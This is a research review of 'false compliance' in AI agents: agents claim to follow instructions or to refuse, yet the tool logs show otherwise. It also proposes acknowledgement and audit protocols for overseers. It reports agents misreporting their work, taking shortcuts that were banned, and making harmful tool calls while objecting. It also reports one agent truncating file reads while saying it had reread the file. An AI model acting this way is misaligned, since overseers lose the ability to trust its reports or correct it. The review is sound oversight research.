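The verbal compliance rate (VCR) is the share of sessions in which the agent's text claims to follow the instructed method. The actual compliance rate (ACR) is the share in which the tool log shows that the agent followed it. Each of the six models ran ten sessions with each of the four wordings of the request. The table shows the percentage of files that the agents read individually.

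| Model | "Check these files" | "Do NOT batch read" | From a senior auditor | With a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 100 | 31 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 93 | 60 | 70 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 62 | 48 |

In the first column, which Shin treats as the default, no model read any file individually, although at least 90% of the sessions contained a claim of compliance. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the method all ten times and used the shortcut each time, a gap of 100 percentage points.

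Shin presents this as a universal pattern, but it comes from the weakest wording of the instruction. "Check these files" doesn't rule out a batch tool, so it isn't clear how explicit the instruction was in those sessions. With an explicit ban, four of the six models read at least 90% of the files individually. GPT-4o, however, read none under the ban but 62% when the request came from a senior auditor. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

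In another experiment, Shin removed the shortcut tools, and the average share of files read individually rose from 0% to 74.7%. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini reached 100%, and Llama reached 24%. This shows that two of the three models were able to do the job as instructed, but not that they became more inclined to obey, because there was no longer any other way to do it.

A shortcut tool can't explain every failure. Compliance was only 4% for an instruction to find and mask personal data before analysing a file, though there was no batch tool, compared with 97% for an instruction to record a reason for each decision. Shin attributes this to training that rewards helpful-sounding text regardless of how the model produced it, so models follow a procedure when it also improves the text. This explanation fits both results, but testing it would require comparing models trained with different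 rewards.

The paper only briefly describes its experiment closest to an update during a task. In 60 sessions, the user sent a correction partway through. A single correction repaired the agent's behaviour in all 30 sessions that used the default wording. Even if these sessions were independent, the true success rate could be as low as about 90%, but that is still far above the zeros in the table. An agent that ignores a method in the original request may well follow it once the user objects.

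Shin doesn't describe in detail what counted as a repair. It isn't clear whether the agents went back to files they had already processed in a batch, or how long the new behaviour lasted. The user also has to know that a correction is needed, and an agent that has just claimed to be reading every file gives no sign of it. If nearly every agent complies after a correction, an "understood" in reply will usually be true. The overseer's confidence should then come from the record of successful corrections, because the reply adds almost no further evidence.

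### Whether text can reveal the gap

Shin also claims that neither people nor language models can reliably detect the gap from text alone. In a test of this claim, nine non-expert volunteers read the text from 29 test items, without tool logs, and judged whether the agent had complied fully, partly or only in words. The agent had complied in 15 of the items, and the majority verdict was wrong on all 15. The volunteers agreed only slightly more often than chance (Fleiss' kappa of 0.13).

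Someone guessing at random among the three answers would get all 15 wrong only about 0.2% of the time, so the volunteers were probably not just guessing. They were evidently reluctant to call a session compliant, and this bias could have led them to miss all 15 even if the text contained useful clues.

Six language models that judged the same items were right 40% to 53% of the time on average, and 60% at best. Shin compares this with the 33% expected from guessing among three answers. But calling every item compliant would have scored 15 out of 29, or 52%, so it isn't clear that the models found anything in the text, and neither experiment settles the question.

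Shin's main support for the claim is a theorem based on the *data processing inequality*, a standard result in information theory. Let Y be the agent's text, B its behaviour and f(Y) any judgement that a reader makes from the text alone. The inequality is

I(B; f(Y)) ≤ I(B; Y)

I stands for *mutual information*, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The inequality means that a reader can't get more information about the agent's behaviour from the text than the text contains. That upper limit, on the right, could be anything from nothing to everything there is to know, so the inequality alone can't show that the text reveals nothing.

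To get to the stronger conclusion, Shin considers the residual

D = B − E[B | Y]

The theorem defines the compliance gap in terms of D, the difference between the agent's behaviour B and E[B | Y], the best prediction of that behaviour from the agent's text Y. Its two main assumptions are that the same text can accompany different behaviour and that D is statistically independent of Y. It follows that I(D; f(Y)) = 0, meaning that no reading of the text reveals anything about D. But D is only the part of the behaviour that the text fails to predict, so the theorem doesn't limit how well the text can predict behaviour.

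The independence assumption is also stronger than it looks. Let B be 1 if the agent complied and 0 if it didn't, and let p be the probability of compliance given a particular reply. D is 1 − p if the agent complied and −p if it didn't. Suppose agents comply 90% of the time after a detailed reply and 10% of the time after a vague one. D is then 0.1 or −0.9 after a detailed reply, and 0.9 or −0.1 after a vague one. Its possible values depend on the reply, so D isn't independent of the reply.

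For a yes-or-no measure, D can be independent of the text only if p is the same for every reply or every reply reveals the behaviour with certainty. The theorem's other assumption rules out certainty, so p must be the same for every reply. This means the text is uninformative, which is what the theorem was supposed to prove.

The conclusion holds for a promise that every agent makes, but not for everything an agent might write. If all agents write "Yes, I will read each file individually", p is the same for all of them, and the likelihood ratio is 1. Shin's benchmark hides deliberate errors in the files and scores how many the agent finds. A report that describes such an error is also text, but it is evidence that the agent or one of its tools examined the file.

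### Refusing in words and acting anyway

An agent can also object to an instruction in its text and carry it out anyway. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) gave 30 models 21 ordinary office tools and unethical workplace requests in five languages, such as setting a hiring filter to show only men. In 16,822 of the 194,400 trials, a model made a tool call that had real content and could change something. Another model classed 8.57% of these trials as combining a refusal or ethical objection in the text with a harmful action. In one case, Qwen3-14B objected that a bribe was illegal but still tried to pay it.

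The 8.57% corresponds to about 1,440 cases, or 0.7% of all trials, and isn't the share of refusals that were false. In most trials the model called no tool, so a refusal was fairly reliable overall, but it was much less reliable for some models. Llama-3.1-8B had about 600 such cases in 6,480 trials. Even if it had refused in words every time it made no substantive call, about one in nine of its refusals would have come with a harmful action. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 made no substantive calls.

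The count is uncertain. One of the researchers labelled 83 Portuguese cases by hand and found that only two thirds of those the judge placed in this category belonged there. The judge also missed some that did belong. Correcting for both kinds of error gives an estimate of 12.9% (interval 4.9% to 24.1%), assuming the error rates in Portuguese apply to the other languages.

Bonás and colleagues then replayed the stored tool calls in a simulated company. Of the calls that came with a refusal or objection, 69% changed something, such as a file or a candidate's status. The rest had no effect, so an overseer who judged calls only by whether they looked harmful would have raised some false alarms.

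The judge read the model's final message and all the tool calls from the session, which could run for several rounds. Some of the models may have acted first and objected afterwards. To a supervisor, an objection before the action is a very different sign from one after it, but in both cases the final message misrepresents what happened. A user who reads "I can't make changes in the billing folder" would reasonably assume that the folder is untouched.

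### Four causes of a false "understood"

An agent can say "understood" and then fail to follow the instruction for several reasons, and asking it about the instruction reveals only some of them.

| Cause | In the billing example | If the user asks the agent to explain the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding | The agent takes the rule to cover only the shipped code | The answer is wrong, provided the question brings up the tests |
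| Forgetting | The rule drops out of the context or loses influence | The answer is correct at first and may be wrong later |
| Competing habit | The agent runs its usual formatter over the whole repository | The answer is correct |
| Deliberate misreporting | The agent plans to convert the folder anyway and conceals this | The answer is correct |

The likelihood ratio of a reply depends on which of these causes of failure is most common, so a reply that works well as a check in one setting may be useless in another. In the invented example, 12 of the 20 failing agents gave a wrong answer, as agents that misunderstood the rule would. If all 20 had misunderstood it, the question could have exposed every failure. But if all 20 had failed out of habit, nearly all would have answered correctly, and a correct answer would have been no evidence that an agent would follow the rule.

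Forgetting is unlikely to be the main cause of the failures in these three studies. Kang and colleagues used three-turn conversations, and the trials in Lumen-bench were also short. In Shin's main example, the agent broke its promise in its next action. These experiments provide little evidence about an agent that sincerely writes "understood" but forgets the rule two hours later.

These cases are less conclusive about whether the models misunderstood. A model that objects to a bribe has presumably grasped what is wrong with the request. In the file-reading task, most of the models could follow the method when the user stated it forcefully, but they may have thought it was optional under the default wording. Asking the models whether a batch tool was allowed might have settled this.

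None of the studies can distinguish a competing habit from deliberate misreporting. Removing the shortcut tool would stop both an agent that uses it out of habit and one that planned to use it in secret. Shin calls the behaviour "False Compliance Sycophancy", which suggests that the model is trying to please the user, but the tool log shows only that the model's words and actions differ. The same is true of the agents that named the new goal but kept the old stocks in the simulated hedge fund.

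A promise is a prediction about later actions, and a model can get it wrong without deception. A false report after the fact is more suspicious, because the tool calls that contradict it are usually still in the context. Even then, the model may write "I have read each file" just because such reports usually end that way. Shin's verbal compliance rate counts promises and reports together.

To show that a model misreported deliberately, researchers would need evidence that it had the correct information and gave a false account for a reason. Its private reasoning might contain such evidence, but Kang and colleagues' judge saw only the final responses. Researchers could also vary the incentive by telling half of the agents that a batch call is acceptable as long as they report it. If those agents used batch calls just as often as the others but reported them accurately, the others were probably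 hiding theirs. If they still claimed to have read every file individually, habit would be the more likely explanation.

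## Acknowledgement protocols that can expose a missed change

An acknowledgement can expose a missed change only if an agent that missed it would probably answer differently, which is what the likelihood ratio measures. So a protocol must ask for details that such an agent is likely to get wrong, and something other than the agent must check them. The sequence below does both. The full sequence is only a proposal, but some of its steps come from human practice, and researchers have tested others with AI agents.

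| Step | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 1. The overseer numbers the update. | Borrowed from controllers' data link |
| 2. The agent replies with the number, the old and new rule, the finished work affected and its next action. | Borrowed from readback and the backbrief; a test with agents supports specifying what a reply must contain |
| 3. The agent accepts or answers "unable". | Borrowed from WILCO and UNABLE; tested between pairs of agents |
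| 4. Something other than the agent compares the reply with the update. | Borrowed from hearback; tested with agents on other kinds of claim |
| 5. Irreversible actions wait until the comparison passes. | Tested with agents, with a customer's "yes" in place of the comparison |
| 6. A missing reply raises an alarm. | Borrowed from data link; a related test with agents suggests many false alarms |
| 7. The exchange is repeated after each compaction. | Only proposed |

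The harness keeps the list of numbered updates, so a later message can cancel an earlier one by number ("Update 9 withdraws update 7"). The constraint extractor had no published way to do this.

After a compaction, the harness should first ask the agent to list the updates in force, without quoting them in the question. If the agent leaves out update 7, the summary probably omitted it. If the question quoted the update, the agent could just repeat it, as OpenClaw's agent may have done when Yue asked about the approval rule. After the agent answers, the harness can resend the full text of every update, since an agent may remember an update's number but forget an exception in it.

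### One update, three outcomes

In this invented case, update 7 reads "Don't touch the billing folder, another team is releasing from it tonight." The agent has already converted six files there.

| Field | Correct reply | Fluent but wrong reply |
|---|---|---|
| Update | 7 | 7 |
| Old rule | Convert every file that uses library A | Convert every file that uses library A |
| New rule | Change nothing in `billing/`, tests included, until after the release | Leave the shipped code in `billing/` alone |
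| Finished work affected | Six converted files in `billing/` | None |
| Next action | Run the formatter on `shipping/` only | Run the formatter on the whole repository |
| Answer | Accepted. Should I restore the six files? | Accepted |

A program can reject the wrong reply without understanding the new rule. The harness's log shows six edits in `billing/`, which contradicts "None", and running a formatter on the whole repository would change that folder. The reply's version of the new rule is harder to check, because a small model or a hurried person could accept "Leave the shipped code alone" as a paraphrase. A protocol that asked only for the new rule might therefore accept this reply.

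The correct reply passes, but it contains a question that only the user can answer, so the harness should keep the update open until the user decides about the six files.

In the third outcome, the agent doesn't reply to the update and returns a tool call to convert another shipping file. The harness should count model responses starting from the first logged request that contains the update, because the model couldn't have replied to it earlier. It could raise an alarm after two responses without a reply. An alarm based on minutes would go off whenever a test suite ran for a long time. Until the agent replies, the harness doesn't let it push or deploy anything.

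"Unable" needs a different default here from the one in aviation, where the previous clearance stays in force after a pilot says it. The previous instruction was to convert the billing folder, and the user wrote because that had become a problem. If the agent answers "unable", the harness should block changes to the folder until a person decides what to do.

### What to put in the reply

The update number shows which message the agent is answering, which helps when two updates arrive within a minute. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) uses a similar device in its experiments. Every request has a work order number, and an agent that carries out a step must give that number and a completion code from the original plan. An agent could copy both without doing the step, so an acknowledgement that repeats such identifiers is weak evidence of anything beyond receipt.

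Asking for specific contents improves replies. In *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (2026), agents rewrote their replies at 256 points in collaborations with users. With no added instruction, 52% of the replies failed. Telling agents that the user had seen only the conversation, and none of their other work, lowered this to 50%, a difference that could easily be chance. Adding a list of required contents, including the work done, its result, the next step and where to check the evidence, lowered it to 43%. Despite this real gain, many replies will still be bad, so a protocol has to provide for asking again. The experiment measured how usable the replies were, so it doesn't show whether a fuller reply exposes a missed update.

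The field for finished work addresses a problem that *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes. A user's correction appears in the transcript, but the plan, the selected files and the half-written code still follow the earlier choice. An agent can state the new rule correctly and still act on that older work.

The agent's next action matters because agents sometimes agree on one thing and build another. In *Recommend A, implement A* (2026), a developer recounts a discussion in which an agent argued for putting dates at the start of filenames. The agent then wrote a check that stops when two filenames clash, with an option to override it, although the conversation had not settled on that change. The agent could have read back the agreed design perfectly, and only comparing that design with the code would have revealed the switch.

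That comparison is easier if the agent states its next action in a form that a program can execute. *GenCoord* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested such commitments with pairs of agents in Minecraft. One agent sees an order for a crafting table, and the other sees which of them has to make it. Each proposal is short code that lists the steps the sender will take and the steps it asks its partner to take. The partner can accept the proposal, reject it or counter it. Fixed rules are used to check that the two lists are compatible, the software executes those same steps, and the inventories are checked to confirm that one agent gave the other the planks.

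The coding agent could similarly state the exact formatter command it plans to run, and the harness could compare that with the command it later receives. A counteroffer would be more useful than a bare "unable". For example, the agent could say it can't exclude the folder from the formatter but can format the other folders one by one.

GenCoord checks separately whether the agents kept their commitment and whether the task succeeded, since they may faithfully carry out the wrong plan. In the billing case, an agent could promise to leave only the shipped code alone, keep that promise, and still violate the update. So the harness has to compare the promise with the update as well as the actions with the promise.

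Small models using this format completed as many tasks as they did with free-form messages, and their median time to reach a commitment fell by 68%. This suggests that executable commitments can add little overhead. No user changed the instructions during these tasks, so the experiment doesn't test whether such commitments reveal a missed change.

### Checking the reply against independent records

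*TellOnce* (2026) turns a user's correction into a check that runs in later tasks. If the rule has no conditions or exceptions and a program can test it directly, the check is a program. Otherwise, another model does the check, using a prompt that describes what counts as a violation. A separate reviewer then tries the check on sample cases without seeing the expected answers. If the rule is still ambiguous, TellOnce neither shows it to the agent nor checks it. Leaving the rule out may be reasonable for a general habit, but an update sent during a task would fail silently, so the harness should instead ask the user what the update means.

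A reply also contains claims about past work, such as "I restored the six files." *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) proposes *Proof-Carrying Messages*, in which each claim comes with evidence. A separate service records the agent's tool calls in a log that the agent can't write to. The agent attaches the relevant records to its message, and the receiver checks each claim against them. A claim passes only if the records establish it, fails if they contradict it, and otherwise counts as unproven.

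Ghosh tested this on 926 messages from real runs, of which 712 contained lies of 16 kinds. The receiver accepted 10 of the lies (1.4%). All ten cited a real test pass that was out of date, because the code had since changed and the tests had then failed. Ghosh wrote both the protocol and the lies, so the error rate may not hold for kinds of deception that Ghosh didn't think of.

The same weakness would affect the billing case, because a record that the agent restored six files remains genuine even after a formatter rewrites them. Proof-Carrying Messages also can't prove that something didn't happen, because the sender chooses which records to attach. "I haven't changed anything in billing since your message" is such a claim, so the overseer needs to see the complete log or the folder itself.

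Knowing which instructions were in force when the agent did a piece of work also helps in judging whether an update affects it. *GitHarness* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) saves a snapshot of the work after each successful turn, together with the full requirement at that point. When the user changes the requirement, a separate model writes out the new one in full and picks the earlier snapshot that fits it best. The working agent then continues from a copy of that snapshot or starts over.

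Yang and colleagues tested this on seven-turn tasks in mathematics, databases, web search, software and research, with two models and three harnesses. The method beat the harness's normal way of continuing in all 30 combinations of task area, model and harness. In one set of software tasks, the system solved 74%, but when it had to continue from the latest state every time, it solved 44% and used 3.5 times as many tokens. This is good evidence that work done under old instructions can hold an agent back.

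The rewritten requirement is close to a readback, and restating it more accurately didn't always lead to better work. When Yang and colleagues trained a small model only on task results, it scored 47 out of 100 for matching the true requirement and 70 on the tasks. When they instead rewarded only accurate tracking, the matching score was higher, at 53, but the task score was lower, at 65. Combining the two rewards improved both scores compared with training on results alone.

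The tests changed requirements between turns, so they don't cover an update that arrives in the middle of a run. Yang and colleagues also warn that restoring a suitable snapshot doesn't guarantee that the agent will preserve the unaffected work. Restoring a snapshot also can't recall an email that the agent has already sent.

### Holding back irreversible actions

In *Concordat*, Sikaroudi (2026) tested a gate that withholds tools from an airline's customer-service agent. The airline's policy says that before changing a booking, the agent must describe the change and get an explicit "yes". The harness enforces this by offering the model only lookup tools until the customer's latest message contains "yes", "yep" or "yeah". Any other reply closes the gate again.

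The simulated customers had instructions to resist the first request for confirmation with a message such as "just do it and stop asking". They would say yes if the agent asked again.

| Model | Runs with an unconfirmed change: standard → gated | Tasks passed: standard → gated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 29 → 0 of 128 | 112 → 105 of 128 |
| GPT-4.1 | 13 → 0 of 50 | 20 → 22 of 50 |

Neither difference in task success is statistically significant. The zero violation counts follow from the design, because the experiment used the same keyword test to open the gate and to count violations. The informative results are how often the standard agents broke the rule and how little the gate affected task success. In the first run with Haiku, the standard agent made an unconfirmed change in 13 tasks but still got full marks from the benchmark on 8 of them, because the booking ended up as the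 customer wanted.

The gate sometimes prevented a success. In 11 of the 13 Haiku runs that only the standard agent passed, the gated agent transferred the customer to a human after repeated refusals. Sikaroudi then told the agent to restate the change and ask again, and with GPT-4.1 the gated agent transferred fewer customers than the standard one. The model changed at the same time as the prompt, so this doesn't show that the new prompt was responsible.

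In this experiment the customer confirms to the agent, whereas in a readback the agent confirms to the person. The results therefore support the gate but don't show whether comparing a readback with an update would catch a misunderstanding. The gate also opens for every tool that changes the database, without checking that the next call matches the change the agent described, so an agent could describe one flight, hear "yes" and book another.

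*Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ties each approval to one exact action. Its system gives every permission and relevant fact a version number and records which depend on which others. If a customer changes passenger B's travel date, the choice of B's old flight lapses, but passenger A's approval stands. If the new fare is $120 and the customer's limit was $100, the system asks only about the limit. On airline and retail tasks, the system made three models' actions safer than existing safeguards did.

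An update can cancel an approval in the same way. If the user approves a formatter run on the whole repository and then sends update 7, that approval should lapse. But the method requires developers to specify in advance what each action depends on. This is manageable for flight bookings and much harder for a coding agent that can run any command.

A harness that stopped all work until the comparison passed would be safe but annoying. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, offer a way to choose what has to wait, by sorting actions into four classes:

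- **Idempotent** actions, such as reading a file, don't change the outside world.
- **Reversible** actions, such as creating a file, have an exact undo.
- **Compensable** actions have only a remedy, such as a correction after a mistaken email or a fee for cancelling a ticket.
- **Irreversible** actions, such as deleting the only copy of some data, have no acceptable remedy.

If a late update conflicts with a compensable action, remedying it takes extra resources. If the action is irreversible, the agent can't fully satisfy the update, however capable the model is. Zhai and colleagues present this as a formal result, though it follows directly from the definitions.

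Ways to recover were also tested in simulated jobs such as planning an event. Each update contradicted an action that the agent had already taken but whose effects it could offset with a later one. Another model scored the results from 1 to 5.

| Response to the update | Quality | Finished actions discarded per run |
|---|---|---|
| The agent had the update from the start | 3.79 | 0 |
| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.4 |
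| Go back to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.8 |
| Continue with the update added | 2.78 | 0 |
| Ignore the update | 1.99 | 0 |

With DeepSeek-V3, going back to the earliest conflict worked about as well as a restart and wasted far less work. Going back was only 0.03 points better than continuing with GPT-4o-mini. Neither recovery method matched the quality of having the update from the start, which is a reason to hold risky actions until the agent has confirmed a change.

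The rollback method searches only for compensable and irreversible actions that conflict with the update. In the billing case, the six converted files are reversible edits, so the search would find no conflict and the rollback would leave them as they are. The field for finished work therefore has to cover reversible work too. An action's class can also change over time, since the agent can undo an edit in the billing folder this afternoon but not after the other team ships it tonight.

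For the date-library job, a sensible gate would let the agent keep editing files outside `billing/` while the comparison is pending, but not push code, deploy it or send messages.

### Missing replies and false alarms

An alarm for missing replies works only if agents normally reply. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, told agents to end every message to a customer with a tag for the current stage of the task. Of the eleven models that ran the full set of telecom tasks, seven included the tag at least 93% of the time, and the other four at most 10%. With those four, an alarm for a missing tag would go off almost constantly.

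In separate scripted tasks, agents often left out a required report or called the next tool instead of giving it, mostly while work remained. A reminder reduced the omissions but hardly changed how often agents called a tool instead of reporting. Concordat's method suggests a remedy that neither study tested. The harness could send the model a request without tools, so that it can only answer, and restore the tools afterwards.

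The checking program can also be at fault. GPT-6 Astra wrapped its tags in JSON, a common data format, and the strict checking program rejected every one. After Wang, Wang and Wu removed the wrapper, the tags were correct 100% of the time mid-task but only 48% at completion.

In another test, the harness used the agent's tags to decide when to stop. It ended 22.7% of runs because a tag was missing, and the task completion rate was 13 percentage points lower than when the harness stopped at the first reply without a tool call. The agents had different instructions in the two conditions, so the missing tags may not explain the whole difference. Still, if an acknowledgement is missing, the harness should probably request it again before alerting a person.

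### Canary instructions

As a simpler check, some developers add a harmless, visible habit to the agent's instructions, such as addressing the user as "Mr Tinkleberry". If the habit disappears, they take this as a sign that the agent has stopped following the other instructions too. This is called a *canary instruction*, after the birds that miners carried to detect gas. The rock band Van Halen similarly banned brown M&Ms in its contract to check whether concert promoters had read it.

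The evidence for canaries is mostly anecdotal. One developer who tried something similar found that Claude followed the instructions fairly reliably at the beginning and end of a conversation but often ignored them in the middle, during the real work. The closest controlled test is a set of scripted tasks by Wang, Wang and Wu, one version of which required a tag that never changed. The fixed tag didn't generally close the gap in reporting between the middle of a task and its end. Reporting recovered at the end, when the instruction was furthest back in the context, so a missing canary doesn't prove that the instruction is gone.

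A surviving canary is even weaker evidence that the agent has kept a change of instructions. Developers usually put the canary in a file such as CLAUDE.md, and Anthropic documents that Claude Code loads the project's main instruction file at launch. *Context Loss and How to Prevent It* (2025) explains that instructions in such a file survive compaction. The agent can therefore keep saying "Mr Tinkleberry" after a summary has dropped a billing rule that was given only in conversation.

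Putting the canary and the billing rule in the same message helps only somewhat, because a summary can keep one rule from a message and drop another, as in the runs that Salle and colleagues studied. Each reply also reinforces the canary, as it would an instruction to write in French, but not the billing rule.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of 100 compactions lose the billing rule. If the canary is in a reloaded file and survives 95% of the time whether or not the rule does, seeing it leaves the chance of a lost rule at 40%. If the canary is in the same message as the rule, it might survive in 54 of the 60 cases where the rule survives and in 20 of the 40 where the rule is lost. Seeing the canary then lowers the chance of a lost rule to 20 in 74, or 27%. A missing canary changes the estimate more, raising it to 20 in 26, or 77%.

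### Reflexive replies and inattentive checkers

An agent can give a fixed reply automatically, without fully doing what the reply confirms. In *Claude’s malicious compliance and normalization of deviance*, a developer describes a script that occasionally ordered Claude to reread a file of coding rules and then write "I reread CLAUDE2.md". Claude called the reading tool and wrote the sentence each time, but after reading the whole file once, it began limiting how much the tool returned. Its next seven readings covered 30, 30, 15, 12, 5, 10 and 10 lines, which left out most of the file.

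The developer had required a tool call and an exact sentence, and Claude produced both. A question about a rule near the end of the file would have been a better check, as long as the question changed each time. The answers to the protocol's fields also change, because the affected files and the next action differ from one update to the next. An agent can't fill in all the fields with a stock phrase, although it can still guess or copy.

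Most replies will be correct, so a person who checks every one may start to approve them without reading. Concordat's gate depends on the customer reading the description before typing "yes", and its keyword test would accept "yes, but not that one". Sikaroudi recommends a structured confirmation such as a button, which removes the ambiguity, but people can also click a button without reading. The harness can reduce the person's load by checking the number, file list and command automatically, and showing only the mismatches and open questions.

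Acknowledgements should add few tokens, since users seldom interrupt a run and each update adds one short reply. Concordat cost slightly less than the standard agent with Haiku ($1.64 against $1.76 in the first run with resistant customers) and slightly more with GPT-4.1 ($3.47 against $3.13). Delay can be a much bigger problem. If the user sends update 7 and goes to bed, the agent's question about the six files goes unanswered all night. The gate keeps the agent from pushing anything, but the other team may release the converted files if they are already in the shared code, so the harness would have to alert someone before the release.

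## Checking the agent's actions, files and internal signals

An agent can fill in every field of an acknowledgement correctly and still do the wrong thing, so the overseer has to check the agent's work. The overseer can tell from the update which parts to check.

### Turning an update into a check

To find the diagnostic actions, the overseer writes down what the agent would do under the old instructions and under the new ones. Take three updates to the date-library job:

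| Update | Old instructions | New instructions | Diagnostic action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7. "Don't touch the billing folder" | Convert every file | Convert every file outside `billing/` | Choosing the next file when billing files are on the list, or running the formatter |
| 8. "Store times in UTC, not New York time" | Store 10 pm as 22:00 | Store it as 03:00 the next day (in winter) | Writing code that stores a time |
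| 9. "Billing is free now, go ahead" | Leave `billing/` alone | Convert it with the rest | Converting the billing files, or finishing without them |

The overseer then searches the tool log for the first diagnostic action that the model chose after receiving the update.

An agent's actions show whether it is following a ban only when it has a chance to break it, so converting fifty shipping files after update 7 doesn't count as fifty successes. If a search then lists eleven unconverted billing files and the agent leaves them alone, that counts as one success.

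It is harder to confirm that an agent has taken up a change when the change lifts a restriction. Update 9 is an easy case because the original task requires the agent to convert the billing files once it is allowed to. But if the user had written "You can use the network again", an agent that finished the job offline might have missed the message, or it might not have needed the network.

*When Instructions Change* (Yang, 2026) scores simulated conversations and distinguishes *omission*, breaking an instruction that is in force, from *residue*, still following one that has lapsed. If the user revokes "do not use the first person", a reply without the word "I" isn't evidence of residue. Yang therefore left instructions that only forbid something out of the residue score. These made up 37.8% of all lapsed instructions. A negation word isn't enough to identify them, because 60.2% of the instructions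 with one also asked for something visible, as "Don't write prose, use a table" does.

An answer can also satisfy both the old limit and the new one, as a 400-word answer does when the user raises the limit from 500 words to 800. A 650-word answer would show that the agent no longer applies the old limit, so the overseer could ask for something that takes more than 500 words.

Residue, meaning that an agent still follows a withdrawn instruction, is worth checking for more than once. In *StateWise* (2026), a language model followed withdrawn constraints at a rate of 9% to 13% on every turn after the change, and the rate did not fall later in the conversation. After training, models of 7 to 8 billion parameters tracked the current constraints almost perfectly, but the training roughly doubled the rate of residue in Llama-3.1-8B. An agent's accurate list of current instructions is therefore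 weak evidence that it has stopped following a withdrawn one.

If no diagnostic action comes up, the overseer can create one by continuing a copy of the paused run, as Huang and colleagues did. The overseer would run the copy in an isolated environment and instruct it to format the code and finish the remaining files. The copy starts with the same context as the real agent, so its choice is good evidence of what the real agent would do at that moment.

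### Finding work done under the old instruction

The agent's later actions don't show whether it has corrected its earlier work. To check this, the overseer lists everything the agent wrote, filled in or calculated before it received the update, then picks out the items that the new instruction would change. In the map task, these would include the old starting point in the "From" field.

A text search will find code that still calls an old function, but it won't identify numbers the agent calculated with that function. To test a number, the overseer has to recalculate it for a case where the old and new instructions give different results. For example, if the new instruction is to use UTC, a date with no time attached may be the same under the old instruction, so checking it might not reveal that the agent missed the change.

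Passing tests can be misleading. If the agent wrote both the code and its test before update 8, both use New York time, so the test passes even if the agent never applies the update. If the agent updates only the code, the test fails, which makes a partial correction easier to notice than a missing one.

*Repair as Representational Work* (2026) uses a procedure that checks both new and old code. The researchers asked a commercial model for a shopping-cart module, then told it to store all amounts of money as whole numbers of the smallest unit, such as cents, and checked the result. After an unrelated request for the three most expensive items, they asked for the full module and checked the rule again. They excluded trials that failed the first check from the second count, because a model that never adopted the rule can't lose it. An overseer also needs both results, because a missed update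 and a forgotten one call for different remedies.

### The date-library job from update to audit

The log of the date-library job might contain the following entries (the case is invented):

| Time | Log entry | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2:30 | The agent converts `accounts/` and generates a file of invoice due dates | None yet, but update 8 will make this work out of date |
| 3:00 | A model request includes update 7 for the first time; the agent has already converted six billing files | Later choices count |
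| 3:10 | The agent converts fifty shipping files | None about update 7 |
| 3:40 | A search lists eleven billing files and four reports; the agent opens the reports | It is following update 7 |
| 4:05 | A model request includes update 8 for the first time | Later choices count |
| 4:10 | The agent writes code that stores a time in UTC | It is following update 8 in new work |
| 5:00 | The harness compacts the conversation | Earlier checks may no longer apply |
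| 5:20 | The agent runs the formatter on the whole repository | It has broken update 7 |

The other team releases at eight, so the overseer audits the billing folder at half past seven. The log contains the formatter command but doesn't list the files it changed. The overseer compares the folder with the version from before the job and finds the six converted files, along with other files the formatter changed. The overseer restores the whole folder, and the release goes ahead.

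At nine the user sends update 9, which withdraws an earlier instruction. The agent then converts the eleven billing files it had skipped, which shows that it has taken up the withdrawal, and reports that the job is finished.

In the final audit, the overseer searches the whole repository for library A and finds the six restored files. The agent's notes still list them as done, because it converted them in the afternoon and nobody told it they had been restored. A check of the agent's actions after update 9 would have missed them.

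For update 8, the overseer picks an invoice due at 10 pm on 3 March in New York. The due-date file should now list 3 am on 4 March, but it still lists 10 pm on 3 March. The code in `accounts/` has the same error, even though its tests pass. The agent followed update 8 in every line it wrote after 4:05, so only a check of its earlier work could reveal these errors.

### How much a clean record proves

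Suppose an overseer has checked *n* diagnostic actions and found no violation. If the agent breaks the rule with probability *p* each time, independently, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works for large *n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

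| Clean checks | Upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

After 30 clean checks, an agent could still plausibly break the rule in up to 9.5% of opportunities. The true rate may be far lower, but showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 clean checks, and few updates produce that many diagnostic actions in one run.

Actions in one session also aren't independent, because they share a context. Suppose a summary drops the billing rule in one session out of ten, and the agent then breaks it at every opportunity. If thirty actions in one session are clean, the rule is probably still working there. But those actions count as only one observation of how often sessions lose the rule, so the upper bound on that rate is 95%, at 95% confidence. Thirty clean sessions would lower the bound to 9.5%.

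A clean record can also go out of date within a session. In the invented case, the success at 3:40 came before the compaction at 5:00, so it couldn't be used to predict the formatter run at 5:20. Even without compaction, an agent may suddenly break a rule it has followed for several turns. *From Drift to Snap*, a forum post, describes models doing this, most often around turn 10. One violation can lead to more. Menon and colleagues found that agents often continue drift already present in their context. For this reason, *SafetyDrift* (2026) argues that monitors should follow the whole sequence of actions. Its monitor detected 94.7% of violations, with 3.7 steps of warning.

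Testing copies of a paused run avoids part of this problem. If the overseer continues 30 copies independently from the same saved state, they share the same starting context but the model's random choices differ. If none of them fails, 9.5% is a valid upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence, but only for that state and that test.

### Thirty-three checks per task

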